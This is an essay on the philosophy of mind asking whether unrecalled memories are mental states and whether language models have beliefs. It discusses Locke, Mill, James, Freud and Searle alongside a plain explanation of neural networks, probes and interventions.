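# Are dormant mental states mental, and do neural networks have beliefs?

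## What do the two disputes ask?

A dormant mental state is one that is not currently active or conscious but that the person who has it can retrieve. The standard case is a memory nobody is recalling. Suppose a woman learned at school that Lima is the capital of Peru and is now in a dreamless sleep. Her friends would still say that she knows what the capital of Peru is, although she isn't thinking about Peru. The question is whether her knowledge, while she sleeps, is an inactive state of her mind or a non-mental condition of her brain that will produce a mental state once somebody wakes her and asks.

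A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents a similar case. Its developers have finished training it, which produced a large file of numbers. Whenever someone loads the file and types in a question about Peru's capital, the program prints "Lima". At the moment, the file sits unloaded on a disk. The dispute about the model is more basic than the one about the sleeper, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a network has any beliefs or goals even while it is running. Some judge by how well talk of beliefs predicts what the network will do, others by what researchers find inside it.

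### Dormant, occurrent and unconscious states

An occurrent mental state is one that is active now, such as the thought a person is having. When the woman wakes, hears the question and thinks "Lima", her belief is occurrent. An hour later, when she is thinking about breakfast, it is dormant again. Philosophers mostly call dormant states "standing" or "dispositional". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains "dispositional" with the example of a runner called Corina. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, provided there are conditions in which she would run one. Likewise, the woman already holds her dispositional belief while she sleeps. A dispositional belief differs from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief she does not yet hold, such as that Lima has more than nine bakeries.

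People often explain the difference by comparing memory to a warehouse. The woman's memory stores a representation of the fact about Lima. Her belief is occurrent while she has the representation out for use in reasoning or planning, and dormant the rest of the time. The comparison is useful, but it leaves open what "out for use" means.

Gary Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, complained that philosophers constantly appeal to the distinction between occurrent and dormant states but have never explained it in detail. He found two accounts that they commonly presuppose. One equates occurrent states with conscious states. The other equates dormant states with dispositions, so that an occurrent state is a disposition showing itself, as when brittle glass shatters. Bartlett argued that neither account is adequate and proposed that occurrent states are active states.

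Trouble for the equation with consciousness is not hard to find. Suppose the woman is booking a flight to the Peruvian capital and picks Lima from a list of airports while her whole attention is on the price. Her belief about Lima steers her choice, yet she may not be aware of it at all. This is an active unconscious state: one that is influencing thought or behaviour now without the subject's being aware of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* allows for such cases when it says that "online" attitudes are often conscious but not always, and that other people sometimes recognise a person's attitudes better than the person does, especially where the truth would be embarrassing. (Propositional attitudes are stances toward a claim, such as believing, wanting or intending that something be so.)

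Active unconscious states and dormant states are easy to confuse because the subject is unaware of both. But the flight-booker's belief is having an effect and the sleeper's is not, so evidence that active unconscious states are mental is not evidence that dormant ones are. If a psychologist showed that hidden resentments shape people's choices, that would show that some mental states are unconscious, but it would not tell us whether a resentment is still a mental state when it has no effect.

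A less obvious fault in equating dormant states with dispositions is that the states may also be active. The equation owes much of its appeal to Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) treated knowing as a matter of what a person is able and prone to do. Ryle pointed out that nobody would describe a man as knowing something for two minutes, pausing for breath and then starting to know it again, as we might describe him running. In *Dispositions and Occurrences*, Alston (1971) granted that a concept can be purely dispositional, so that a sentence using it means only that the person would do certain things under certain conditions. But he denied that the state itself must then be nothing but a disposition, since something may still be going on in a state we identify by what it would lead to. If Alston is right, calling the sleeper's knowledge dispositional does not establish that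 it is inactive, and Ryle's remark about the verb "know" cannot settle what is happening in her head.

Bartlett's word "active" also needs defining. On a causal reading, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as common, an attitude is active when it is influencing behaviour or other mental states. Bartlett's follow-up paper, *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States*, instead takes occurrent states to be processes, so a state is active when something is happening in the state itself. The two readings can classify the sleeper's memory of Lima differently. Even if it has no effect on anything she does or dreams, we would still need neuroscience to determine whether the tissue that stores it is quiet. Some philosophers also find the phrase "occurrent state" awkward, because events occur, whereas states obtain. Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, argued that explaining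 how one thing could be both a state and an event is harder than defenders of the idea suppose. The distinction is still usable in clear cases, and the sleeper is about as clear a case of a dormant state as there is.

### Four marks of the mental

Whether a dormant state is mental depends on what makes anything mental, and philosophers have proposed several "marks of the mental". Some treat a mark as a strict definition, so that all and only the things that have it are mental. Pernu (2017), in *The Five Marks of the Mental*, treats the marks more loosely, as signs. He compares them with the marks of living things, such as growth, metabolism and reproduction, not all of which a living thing must show. Four of the proposed marks are relevant to the case of the sleeper.

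People have *privileged access* to their own minds, meaning that they know them in a way nobody else can. The woman can tell that she has a toothache without watching herself wince, whereas her dentist has to rely on what she says and does. She has no such access to her knowledge about Lima while she is asleep. When she is awake, she has a method of sorts, which is to ask herself the question and have the answer arrive as an occurrent thought. The blog post *Privacy and dispositional beliefs* describes this method for a similar case. Nobody else can look up her answer that way. It is debatable, though, whether the method gives her access to the stored state or only to the thought it produces. If it is only to the thought, she lacks privileged access to the stored state even when she is awake.

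*Consciousness* here means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. The strict form of this mark counts only conscious states as mental, which excludes the sleeper's knowledge. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that a man cannot think at any time, waking or sleeping, "without being sensible of it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's history of ideas about consciousness). His contemporary Leibniz disagreed and allowed for degrees of consciousness, perhaps down to thoughts that were not conscious at all. A weaker form of the mark, which John Searle defended in 1992, requires only that a mental state be at least potentially conscious. The sleeper's knowledge passes that test, since waking the sleeper and asking a question would bring it to mind.

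*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a belief about Peru is about Peru. Franz Brentano proposed in the nineteenth century that all mental phenomena have it and no physical phenomenon does. If the woman's stored memory is still about Peru while she sleeps, it meets Brentano's criterion all night. But an atlas on her shelf is also about Peru, and nobody thinks the atlas has a mind. The usual reply is that the atlas is about Peru only because people read it that way, while a belief needs no reader. Anyone who uses intentionality to argue that the dormant memory is mental therefore has to explain how the memory differs from the closed atlas while she sleeps.

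*Causal role.* Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts the conditions into inputs, outputs and relations to other states, and the Lima case has all of them. The woman acquired the belief from evidence, her schoolbook. It disposes her to act as if Lima were the capital, for example by flying there if she has business with the Peruvian government. It also combines with her other beliefs, so if she is told that an embassy is in the capital, she will conclude that it is in Lima. Functionalists count potential effects as well as actual ones, so her belief qualifies even while she sleeps. One can even call the stored belief a cause of her answer when she is asked. In Fred Dretske's terms, the question is the triggering cause, and the stored belief is a structuring cause, part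 of why that question gets the answer "Lima" and not "Quito".

Because these marks conflict, philosophers who rank them differently reach different verdicts. On the standard view in the literature on belief, the sleeper believes that Lima is the capital as fully as anyone does. Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, concluded instead that the mind consists only of occurrent attitudes and experiences. In *The Narrow Mind*, a draft paper on the same argument, Gertler counted dormant states as mental, but "only derivatively", because they can become occurrent or shape occurrent thought. Palermos, writing on the theory of knowledge, considered a more drastic option called epistemic presentism, on which there are no dispositional beliefs and a person believes only what she is currently thinking. The sleeper would then not know the capital of Peru until she woke up and thought of it.

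Gertler argues that this dispute is about more than the word "mental", because the boundary of the mind is also the boundary of the self, which we appeal to when we explain what people do and tell one person from another. That is a fair reason to take the dispute seriously, but it persuades only those who agree that the mind and the self have the same boundary.

### Networks, probes and interventions

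A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Its smallest working part, a unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed rule, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.1, the total is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. A layer is a bank of such units, and the numbers that come out of one layer go into the next. In symbols, a simple layer computes

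h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W and b hold numbers that training has fixed, f is the rule and h is the list that comes out. The fixed numbers are the network's weights. The numbers in h are its activations, which the network computes afresh for every input.

A language model is a large neural network that predicts text. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, which include steps that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Peru is", a well-trained model gives most of the probability to "Lima". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to predict the next one.

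Training begins with random weights. The developers run the network on a huge amount of text and give each prediction a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Developers usually follow this with further training on answering questions and following instructions. The adjustments make "Lima" the likely continuation because "Lima is the capital of Peru" and similar sentences occur many times in the training text, not because anyone typed the sentence into the file.

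The model on the disk has weights but no activations, so it is less active than any sleeping person, whose brain keeps working. A model writing a pancake recipe may be a closer match for a waking person with a dormant belief about Peru, because it has activations but none of its output concerns Peru.

Researchers look inside networks with two main kinds of tool. One is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs the network on several hundred true and several hundred false sentences, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart. The researcher then tests it on new sentences. If it sorts these correctly too, the activations carry information that correlates with truth, at least in sentences of that sort. This does not show that the network uses that information. Because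 a probe works on activations, it cannot be used on a model that is not running.

Researchers can go further with a causal intervention, in which they change activations or weights and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. For example, they could record the activations from a run on "The capital of Chile is" and insert some of them, at one layer, into a run on the sentence about Peru. If the output switches to "Santiago", those activations helped determine which capital the model named. Researchers could also edit the weights until the model names Cusco as Peru's capital, and then ask where Peru's congress sits. If it still answers Lima, that would suggest the edit changed little more than the model's wording.

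### Conscious, mental, or merely useful to mention

Writers on both disputes often run together whether a state is conscious, whether it is mental, and whether it is useful to speak as if it were there. The sleeper's knowledge is not conscious, and the dispute is over whether it is mental. Nobody doubts that it is useful to mention, since "she knows the capital of Peru" predicts what she will say if asked at breakfast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early, although no line of its code contains that instruction. It helps an opponent to treat the program as if it believed in early queen moves, but most philosophers would still decline to say that it literally has the belief.

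Some philosophers see less of a gap between finding it useful to say that a system has beliefs and the system really having them. According to a mild form of instrumentalism, beliefs are real in the way the equator is real. It can be true that a country lies on the equator even though the equator is not a physical line. Daniel Dennett, who held a view of this sort, used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

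Keeping the two questions separate reveals premises missing from some arguments. "The model is not conscious, so it has no beliefs" needs the premise that only conscious states are beliefs, which would also mean that the sleeper loses her knowledge of Peru while she is asleep. Searle requires only that a mental state could become conscious, so she keeps her knowledge because she can wake up. His requirement excludes the model only if nothing in it could ever become conscious, which needs a separate argument. "Talk of beliefs predicts the model's answers, so it has beliefs" needs the premise that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it successfully predicts what it does. Older writers mostly thought that thermostats and chess computers counted as believers only on theories that tie belief closely to dispositions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that language models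 challenge this assumption, because they might qualify on a wider range of theories if their inner representations are complex enough.

Both disputes apply to a neural network stored as a file on a disk. If Gertler is right, a sleeper's knowledge derives its mental status from the thoughts it can give rise to, and the file could derive mental status in the same way only if the running network has occurrent mental states. A functionalist who counts potential effects need not show that it has them, but must say how much may be missing before a potential effect stops counting, since the sleeper needs only to wake up, while the file needs a computer, a program to load it and somebody to type the question.

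## Is a memory that nobody is recalling still a mental state?

John Locke's view that nobody can think without being aware of it made stored memories hard for him to explain. In his *Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he described keeping ideas in memory as having a power to revive perceptions we have had before. On that account, the idea of Lima is not in the sleeping woman's mind overnight, but she has the ability to form it again when someone wakes her and asks about Peru.

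This leaves open whether the ability is itself part of her mind. One could say it is, because it is a power of the mind and a woman who never learned the fact lacks it. One could also say that having a power only means that certain things would happen under certain conditions, and that physiologists should explain what makes this true of her while she sleeps. Philosophers in nineteenth-century Britain argued for both answers.

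### Hamilton's hidden knowledge and Mill's reply

Sir William Hamilton, who became a professor at Edinburgh in 1836, claimed that most of what we know lies outside consciousness but still in the mind. John Stuart Mill criticised the idea that there could be unconscious states of mind in his 1865 book *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy*, in the chapter "Sir William Hamilton's Doctrine of Unconscious Mental Modifications".

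William James set out the case for a view like Hamilton's in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) before rejecting it. Most people seldom think about the pattern on their furniture, but they would quickly notice if it changed. They may be unable to say whether a familiar door opens inwards or outwards, yet they never push it when it needs a pull. We act on far more knowledge than we are thinking about at the time, and we can recall much of it at will. Defenders of unconscious ideas concluded that all this knowledge must be in the mind the whole time, influencing our conscious thoughts from outside consciousness.

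The examples support only part of the conclusion. Someone reaching for the correct side of a door is using her knowledge of the door, so that knowledge is an active unconscious state. The sleeper, however, isn't using her knowledge of Lima. Only the remark about calling things up at will applies to her, and Locke's power to revive perceptions would explain that ability just as well.

Mill's definition of the mental excluded Hamilton's hidden knowledge. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he defined the phenomena of mind as our feelings, a word he used broadly enough to cover thoughts. He took the laws of mind to be the laws by which feelings produce one another, and he assigned to physical science any law by which a state of the body directly produces a state of mind. By this standard the sleeper's knowledge is not a phenomenon of mind, because she is not feeling or thinking anything. But Hamilton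 had no reason to accept the definition, so Mill cannot use it to refute him.

Mill accepted that things exist while nobody is aware of them. He believed that Calcutta existed although he was not perceiving it, but he analysed this as belief only in a "Permanent Possibility of Sensation". If he were suddenly on the banks of the Hooghly, he would have the sensations that lead people to say Calcutta is there. That possibility would remain even if every inhabitant left the city or died.

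A follower of Hamilton could argue that if a lasting possibility of sensation is enough for an unseen city to exist, a lasting possibility of recall should be enough for an unrecalled memory to exist. Mill could grant this and still deny that the memory is mental, since he used permanent possibilities to explain what we mean by matter and contrasted them with sensations. But the memory doesn't look much like matter as Mill described it. He wrote that we leave the possibilities of sensation behind when we change our place, and that they are possibilities for other people too. The woman takes her memory of Lima wherever she goes, and nobody else can recall it for her. These differences don't show that the memory is mental, because she also takes her cat allergy everywhere and nobody else can have her allergic reactions, yet an allergy is not a state of mind. A defender of dormant mental states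 therefore needs to point to something that the memory has and the allergy lacks, and the obvious candidate is that the memory is about something.

James McCosh, a professor at Belfast, continued the quarrel in 1866 with *An Examination of Mr. J. S. Mill's Philosophy*, which has a chapter on memory, belief and unconscious mental operations. McCosh attacked Mill's philosophy as a whole, but Mill answered only the parts that concerned his book on Hamilton. McCosh published a rejoinder in 1868, which Mill thought added little of value.

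### James's brain paths

James complained that most writers were vague about what past experience leaves behind in the brain, and he made a specific proposal. He began by arguing that to remember an event, a person must both have an image of it and place it in her own past, as something she lived through. The return of the image is not enough, just as a clock that strikes today does not remember striking yesterday, however similar the strokes.

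Merely knowing that Lima is the capital of Peru does not meet this standard, because she can know it without remembering how she learned it. Suppose, though, that she also remembers the lesson, in which a teacher pointed to Lima on a wall map. James would call the teacher's pointing *n*, the past event. Its setting, *o*, includes the classroom, the year and the fact that she was there. Some present thought, *m*, serves as the cue, perhaps hearing a colleague mention Peru. The parts of the brain that are active when she thinks of *m*, *n* and *o* are M, N and O, and experience has formed paths between them:

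M — N — O

The path from M to N lets the colleague's remark bring back the teacher's pointing. The path from N to O brings back the classroom with it, so she takes the scene for something that happened to her, not something she is making up. She retains the memory while the paths are quiet and recalls it when they are excited. James thought that retention meant only liability to recall, since the only proof that someone has retained a memory is that she recalls it. He considered retention a feature of the brain's structure and "not a fact of the mental order at all". Recall has both a bodily side, the excitement of the paths, and a mental side, the conscious view of the past event and the belief that one experienced it.

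James insisted on the path from N to O because he rejected an account by the physician Henry Maudsley. Maudsley had suggested that an experience modifies the nerve elements involved, and that when they become active again, the modification makes us recognise the experience as a repeat. James replied that wear in N could only make the next excitation smoother and faster. He compared this to a gutter, which each shower wears deeper without bringing it into contact with earlier showers. In James's own example, he sees a painting in a friend's room and vaguely feels he has seen it before, then realises that it is a copy of part of a Fra Angelico in the Florentine Academy. He argued that this is a memory because the brain tracts for the Academy and for his visit there have become active as well.

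If James was right, what lasts in the sleeper's brain is a set of connections, and the scene of the lesson exists only when those connections are in use. Nothing in her head would then be the memory of the lesson in the way that a photograph in a drawer is a picture of a wedding. That makes it harder to say what in her brain is about the lesson while she sleeps, but not impossible, because a pattern of connections might carry information even when nothing is passing along it. Neuroscientists have also since learned much about memory traces that James could only guess at.

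James's step from "retention is brain paths" to "retention is not mental" needs another premise. Recall also consists partly of activity in brain paths, and James counted recall as mental, so he cannot have thought that being physical prevents a thing from being mental. Retention differs from recall because it lacks a conscious side. His verdict therefore depends on the claim that a state with no conscious side has no mental side, which he defended in an earlier chapter of the same book.

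### Can one idea exist in two conditions?

In that chapter James listed ten supposed proofs that unconscious mental states exist and answered each of them, mostly with the same few alternative explanations. One proof concerns trains of thought. Suppose the woman hears "Peru" and then thinks of her aunt. Later she works out that the natural link is an alpaca scarf her aunt used to wear, but she doesn't remember thinking of the scarf. Those who believed in unconscious ideas took such cases to show that she had thought of it unconsciously. James offered two other explanations. She may have thought of the scarf consciously and forgotten it the next instant, or the brain tract for the scarf may have connected the tracts for Peru and her aunt without producing any idea.

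James treated stored knowledge in a similar way. Each subject we learn changes the brain, so that it reacts differently to things. The change may lead us to act much as if we were thinking about the subject, and it also explains why we can think about it when we want to. James called this a "predisposition", a term he borrowed from the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, and said that it was an arrangement of molecules in certain parts of the brain, not an unconscious idea.

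These are arguments from economy. Everybody in the dispute accepted that there are brains and conscious thoughts, and James was trying to show that these can explain the facts without unconscious ideas. If he succeeded, he gave us a reason not to believe in unconscious ideas, though he did not show that there are none. But in 1890 the brain processes he relied on were largely conjectural too. He inferred them from the experience of remembering, which he thought supported only the hypothesis that recalling an event excites partly different brain tracts from those the event itself excited.

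James's answer to the tenth proof was more ambitious. He argued that an idea can exist only in "a fully conscious condition". When it is not conscious, he thought, it does not exist, though a brain process or some other conscious idea may have the same effects. People sometimes discover that they have been in love for weeks without knowing it. In James's view, the lover had a fully conscious feeling all that time and has only now named it. People may also learn, after hearing both letters all their lives, that the sound of B is the sound of P with a vibration of the larynx added. James held that someone who listens for the vibration has a new sensation of B, different from the one she had before. He thought it was a mistake to treat two thoughts about one object as a single idea that was first unconscious and then conscious.

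James was right that the woman's thought of Lima on Monday is a different event from her thought of Lima on Tuesday. This counts against the picture of memory as a warehouse, at least if the picture means that she takes out the same thought each time and puts it back. But someone who thinks that dormant beliefs are mental need not say that they are thoughts. The woman may have one lasting state, acquired at school, and hundreds of passing thoughts that come from it. To rule out the lasting state, James would have to show that everything mental exists only while it is felt. That is plausible for a toothache, since a toothache that nobody feels does not hurt. It is much less plausible for a belief, because we say that she has believed this since she was nine, and no feeling has lasted that long.

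### Freud's three replies

Sigmund Freud thought that a memory stays mental while nobody is recalling it. In *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis* (1912), which he wrote in English for the Society for Psychical Research, he noted that an idea can leave consciousness and later return unchanged, without a new perception. He said we usually explain this by supposing that the idea stayed in the mind while it was latent. He then raised an objection on behalf of the philosophers. The latent idea may not have existed as anything psychological, but only as a physical disposition for the same idea to occur again.

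This is very close to James's view, although Freud did not name him. Eric Thomas Weber points out that Freud's longer essay of 1915, *The Unconscious*, reuses many arguments James had already answered, again without acknowledging him. Weber also argues against scholars who count James as a supporter of the Freudian unconscious. His reading is convincing, at least on stored memories, because James said outright that retention is purely physical.

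Freud replied that the objection goes far beyond the proper domain of psychology, begs the question by assuming that "conscious" and "mental" mean the same, and denies psychology the right to explain something as common as memory by its own means.

The complaint about going beyond psychology also applies to Freud. Suppose we observe an idea on Monday and again on Tuesday. If saying that a physical disposition persisted in between goes beyond these observations, so does saying that an idea did. Freud admitted that we have no means of guessing what form the idea took during that time.

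Anyone who relies on a definition like Mill's can fairly be accused of begging the question. The charge also has some force against James, because his argument about ideas in two conditions assumes that an idea exists only in being felt. It does not apply to his argument from economy, which does not make that assumption.

But Freud was open to the same charge. He said that we are "accustomed" to suppose that the idea stays in the mind, but someone who doubts this will not accept the custom as evidence. A few lines later he proposed the name "unconscious" for latent ideas that we have some reason to think exist in the mind, and gave memory as an example, though whether we have such a reason in the case of memory was the point in dispute. Both men could describe ordinary forgetting and remembering in their own terms, so the facts they shared did not settle the disagreement.

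James's chapter on memory supplies the material for a better argument than Freud's complaint that the objection takes memory away from psychology. That complaint can look like a defence of professional territory, and botanists rely on chemistry to explain why leaves are green without anyone objecting. James explained why cramming for an examination works so badly. He said that facts a student learns in a few hours form few associations with anything else she knows, while facts she returns to over many days, and compares with other facts, become connected to so many others that she has many ways of getting back to them. He switched to what he called "mental terms" to say this. We would likewise explain why the woman remembers the capital of Peru and has forgotten the capital of Bolivia by talking about what she has thought about each country and how the facts bear on one another. We would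 not know how to explain it by tracing paths through her brain.

If the best explanations of recall refer to what the stored facts are about, we have reason to think that the stored states are about something and belong to psychology. James could reply that the relations held between the woman's conscious thoughts when she was learning, and that only their physical effects remain. This reply is consistent, but it means that a psychologist who wants to explain the answer she gives tomorrow must go back to what she was thinking years ago, and can say nothing about her mind in the years between.

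### Bernheim's order

Freud did not think that memory alone made the subject interesting, so he turned to an experiment by the French physician Hippolyte Bernheim. Bernheim hypnotized a man, ordered him to carry out some action at a fixed time after waking, say half an hour later, and then woke him. The man seemed to be in his ordinary condition and remembered nothing of the hypnosis. At the set time he felt an impulse to perform the action, and did so consciously but without knowing why.

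According to Freud, the order was latent in the man's mind for the half-hour, and then the idea of the action became conscious. The order itself, the physician's influence and the memory of the hypnosis all stayed unconscious. Yet the order moved the man to act, so Freud concluded that it was both active and unconscious. He didn't report how many subjects there were or any check on whether people who claimed to remember nothing were telling the truth, so this is better evidence of what he thought possible than of how often it happens.

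Suppose it happened as he described. When the man acts, the order is an active unconscious state. Even if everyone agreed that it was mental then, it would not follow that it was mental ten minutes earlier, before it had made him do anything.

The ten minutes are not a clear case of dormancy either. The physician gave no signal, so something in the man had to keep track of the time, and that process may have involved the order throughout. A cleaner test would use a cue. Bernheim might order the man to open the window when the physician takes out a handkerchief, and nothing need happen in the meantime. James's diagram easily fits this version, with the handkerchief as *m*, the idea of opening the window as *n*, and the hypnosis as *o*. While the man waits, he has only the paths. When he sees the handkerchief, the path from M to N works but the path from N to O does not, so he gets the idea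 without remembering where it came from.

James's discussion of hypnosis suggests other explanations. He thought that people are conscious during a trance and forget it afterwards, and he noted that a subject who is told during the trance that he will remember it may remember everything. Forgetting explains why Bernheim's man cannot say where his impulse came from, but not what makes him act. James could attribute the act to a brain process, or to a part of the man's consciousness that has split off from the rest and still contains the order.

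Freud objected to split consciousness because he thought we have no right to speak of a consciousness whose owner is unaware of it. This assumes that there is one owner. A believer in split consciousness can say that each part is aware of its own contents and unaware of the other's, which is strange but not contradictory. Freud preferred to say that consciousness shifts back and forth between two groups of ideas, as in a well-known patient of Dr Azam. But this would not explain Bernheim's man, who is conscious of opening the window while an order he cannot recall is causing him to do it.

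The experiment can still help the case for dormant mental states indirectly. If an order that moves someone without his knowledge is a mental state, then some mental states are not conscious, and James loses his main reason for saying that retention is not mental. But this gives us no positive reason to count the order as mental before it takes effect. Someone could hold that a state is mental whenever it is active, conscious or not, and that the rest of the time there is only a physical arrangement.

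The man acted at half past three on the same order he had received at three, but this does not by itself show that the order was in his mind in between. A pianist can play the same waltz at both times without playing it silently in the meantime. Someone who thinks the order was in his mind throughout would have to show that an order is more like a possession, which we keep while we are not using it, than like a performance. The way we ordinarily talk about beliefs and intentions is some evidence for this, although James would have said that ordinary talk led psychologists into the confusion in the first place.

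### The preconscious and the unconscious proper

Freud drew a distinction from cases like Bernheim's that describes the sleeper's belief more precisely than the word "unconscious" does. He had thought that latent ideas were latent because they were weak, and that they became conscious once they grew strong enough. He now called latent ideas of this kind *preconscious*. They can enter consciousness easily and return at any time. He kept the term *unconscious* for ideas that stay out of consciousness however strong and active they become. A patient who tries to bring such an idea to mind feels a repulsion against it, and the analyst encounters what Freud called resistance.

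The woman's belief about Lima is preconscious by this test, because nothing stops it from coming to mind when someone asks. Most of Freud's evidence, however, concerned the unconscious proper. He described a hysterical woman who vomits because of an unconscious idea that she is pregnant. He also claimed that healthy people make slips of the tongue and forget names because strong unconscious ideas interfere. In each case he inferred a hidden idea from its effects, and the inference depends on the analyst reading the patient correctly. Even if every such reading were correct, it would be evidence only about ideas that produce effects, and the belief about Lima has no such effects.

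"Preconscious" also differs slightly in meaning from "dormant", because a preconscious thought can be active. In his account of dreams, Freud wrote that a train of thought from the day can stay partly active during sleep, then join up with a repressed childhood wish and emerge as a dream. He called these leftover thoughts preconscious. If the woman had spent the evening worrying about a flight to Lima, her worry might be preconscious and active all night, while her knowledge that Lima is the capital was preconscious and dormant.

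She is certain of what she knows and would answer at once, so Freud's older picture, which suggests that her knowledge is a weak idea, does not describe it well. Her knowledge is weak only in being inactive, and an inactive idea is not a faint version of an active one. If her knowledge is mental tonight, that must be because of what it is about or what it would do if someone woke her. Searle requires that a mental state be able to become conscious, which would make her readiness to answer important in a way that Freud's clinical cases could not.

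## Must a mental state be conscious, or able to become conscious?

John Searle used an example much like the sleeping woman. A man in a sound, dreamless sleep believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, and Searle asked what fact about the man makes this true. His answer, published in 1990 and developed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), was that the man's brain can cause a conscious thought that Denver is the capital. Searle generalised this into the *connection principle*, which holds that any unconscious state that is about something must be accessible to consciousness, at least in principle.

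He wanted to separate dormant beliefs from other unconscious things in the head. His belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is unconscious most of the time, and so is the myelin that insulates his nerve fibres. The belief is a mental state but the myelin is not, even though he may need it to think.

### Searle's argument

The argument starts from a distinction between real and as-if intentionality. We can say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom and working out the easiest route, but the water isn't trying to do anything. Searle thought that anyone who gave up the distinction would have to count everything as mental, because we can talk about anything in this way. He overstated the danger, since someone could give up the distinction and still insist that talk of aims is justified only when it helps us predict things, which it doesn't for water once we know about slopes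 and gravity. Searle's stronger point was that his belief about the Eiffel Tower does not depend on what stance anybody takes towards him.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, granted the distinction but attacked Searle's use of it. As they read him, his only reason for thinking that potential consciousness makes intentionality real is that he can't think of anything else that would. They complained that he hadn't explained why relative humidity or the time of day couldn't do so instead. The complaint is a little unfair, since Searle did try to show that consciousness can do something that nothing else can.

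Searle assumed that a sleeping man can really believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado. He thought that attributing this belief to the man would explain nothing unless we meant it literally. William James would have disagreed, because he thought a physical arrangement in the brain was enough to explain what the man says after he wakes. Searle took for granted that dormant beliefs are mental and asked what makes them so, so his argument gives someone who doubts that assumption no independent reason to accept it.

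Beliefs and desires also present their objects in one way and not another, a feature Searle called *aspectual shape*. A man who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. The sleeping woman may believe that Lima is the capital of Peru without believing that the city Francisco Pizarro founded is the capital, though they are the same city. Searle added that the aspect must matter to the person who has the belief. Few philosophers would deny this about beliefs, but it is less obvious for everything that scientists call a representation. A vision scientist who says that certain cells represent the slant of a surface need not think that the slant matters to anyone under a particular description. Searle would say that the cells have only as-if intentionality. The scientist could reply that Searle has included a conscious point of view in his definition.

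Searle argued that the man's behaviour can't make it the case that he wants water and not H₂O, since anyone who looks for water is also looking for H₂O. Asking him doesn't help, because we would still have to know what he means by the two words. Searle thought that facts about nerve cells were no better. Even if a perfect brain scanner showed that the man wanted water and not H₂O, we would be inferring the desire from a pattern of firing, using a law that connects the two.

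This is the weakest step. Needing an inference to get from nerve cells to desires shows that we are using two kinds of description, not that the facts about the nerve cells fail to determine the desire. We also need an inference to get from facts about molecules to the fact that a puddle is liquid, and the molecular facts fully determine that. Searle said he wasn't making a point about knowledge, and he accepted that the neural facts are causally sufficient for the mental ones. It is hard to see what else the need for an inference could show.

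Fodor also had a rival account of aspects. On his language-of-thought theory, beliefs and desires involve something like sentences in the brain. A brain sentence with a symbol for water differs from one with symbols for hydrogen and oxygen and leads to different conclusions, whether or not the person is conscious of either.

Searle's best answer to such theories comes from his discussion of zombies, imaginary creatures that have beliefs and desires but are never conscious. Ned Block had objected that the connection principle rules them out for no good reason. Searle replied with an argument from W. V. Quine, who held that a speaker's behaviour always fits more than one translation, so that it can't settle, for example, whether a word means "rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". Searle concluded that there is no fact about whether a zombie wants water or H₂O, and so it wants neither.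 But Quine's argument is about behaviour, whereas Fodor's theory is about what goes on inside the head. Searle also needs to explain how consciousness picks out one aspect. The experience of thinking about water may be little more than hearing the word "water" in one's head, and a word heard in the head seems to need interpreting as much as one spoken aloud.

Searle's last premise was that while the man is asleep, there is nothing to his unconscious beliefs except nerve cells and what they are doing. This was a puzzle because each belief has an aspect, and Searle had argued that nerve cells alone cannot supply one. He thought the only solution was that the sleeping man has a belief in the sense that his brain can cause a conscious thought with that aspect. Searle compared this with calling the liquid in a bottle poison because of what it can do, even when it isn't poisoning anyone. Repression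 or brain damage might prevent the thought from ever occurring, but Searle said that the state would still be of a kind that can cause such a thought.

A functionalist can agree that there is only nerve tissue in the sleeper, since on Searle's view the same tissue produces the thoughts of people who are awake. But the functionalist will add that the tissue has other powers, such as helping her draw conclusions from what people tell her about Peru. Searle thought that functional descriptions only reflect our interests. For example, we say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because we care about staying alive. That may be right about hearts, but a functionalist about belief needs only the facts about what would cause what, and those don't depend on what we care about. Searle himself relied on such a fact when he said that the brain can cause a conscious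 thought.

Searle's view was closer to James's than his talk of literal belief suggests, since both thought that only a physical state exists while a person sleeps. Searle even doubted that the old argument over unconscious mental states was about any fact. He gave the example of people with chronic back pain who fall asleep and whose condition later wakes them. We could say that their pain stopped and started again, or that it continued unfelt. Searle found the second description at least as natural, but he thought the choice was only one of vocabulary, because both describe the same process in the nerves, which can cause felt pain.

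### Rules that nobody can bring to mind

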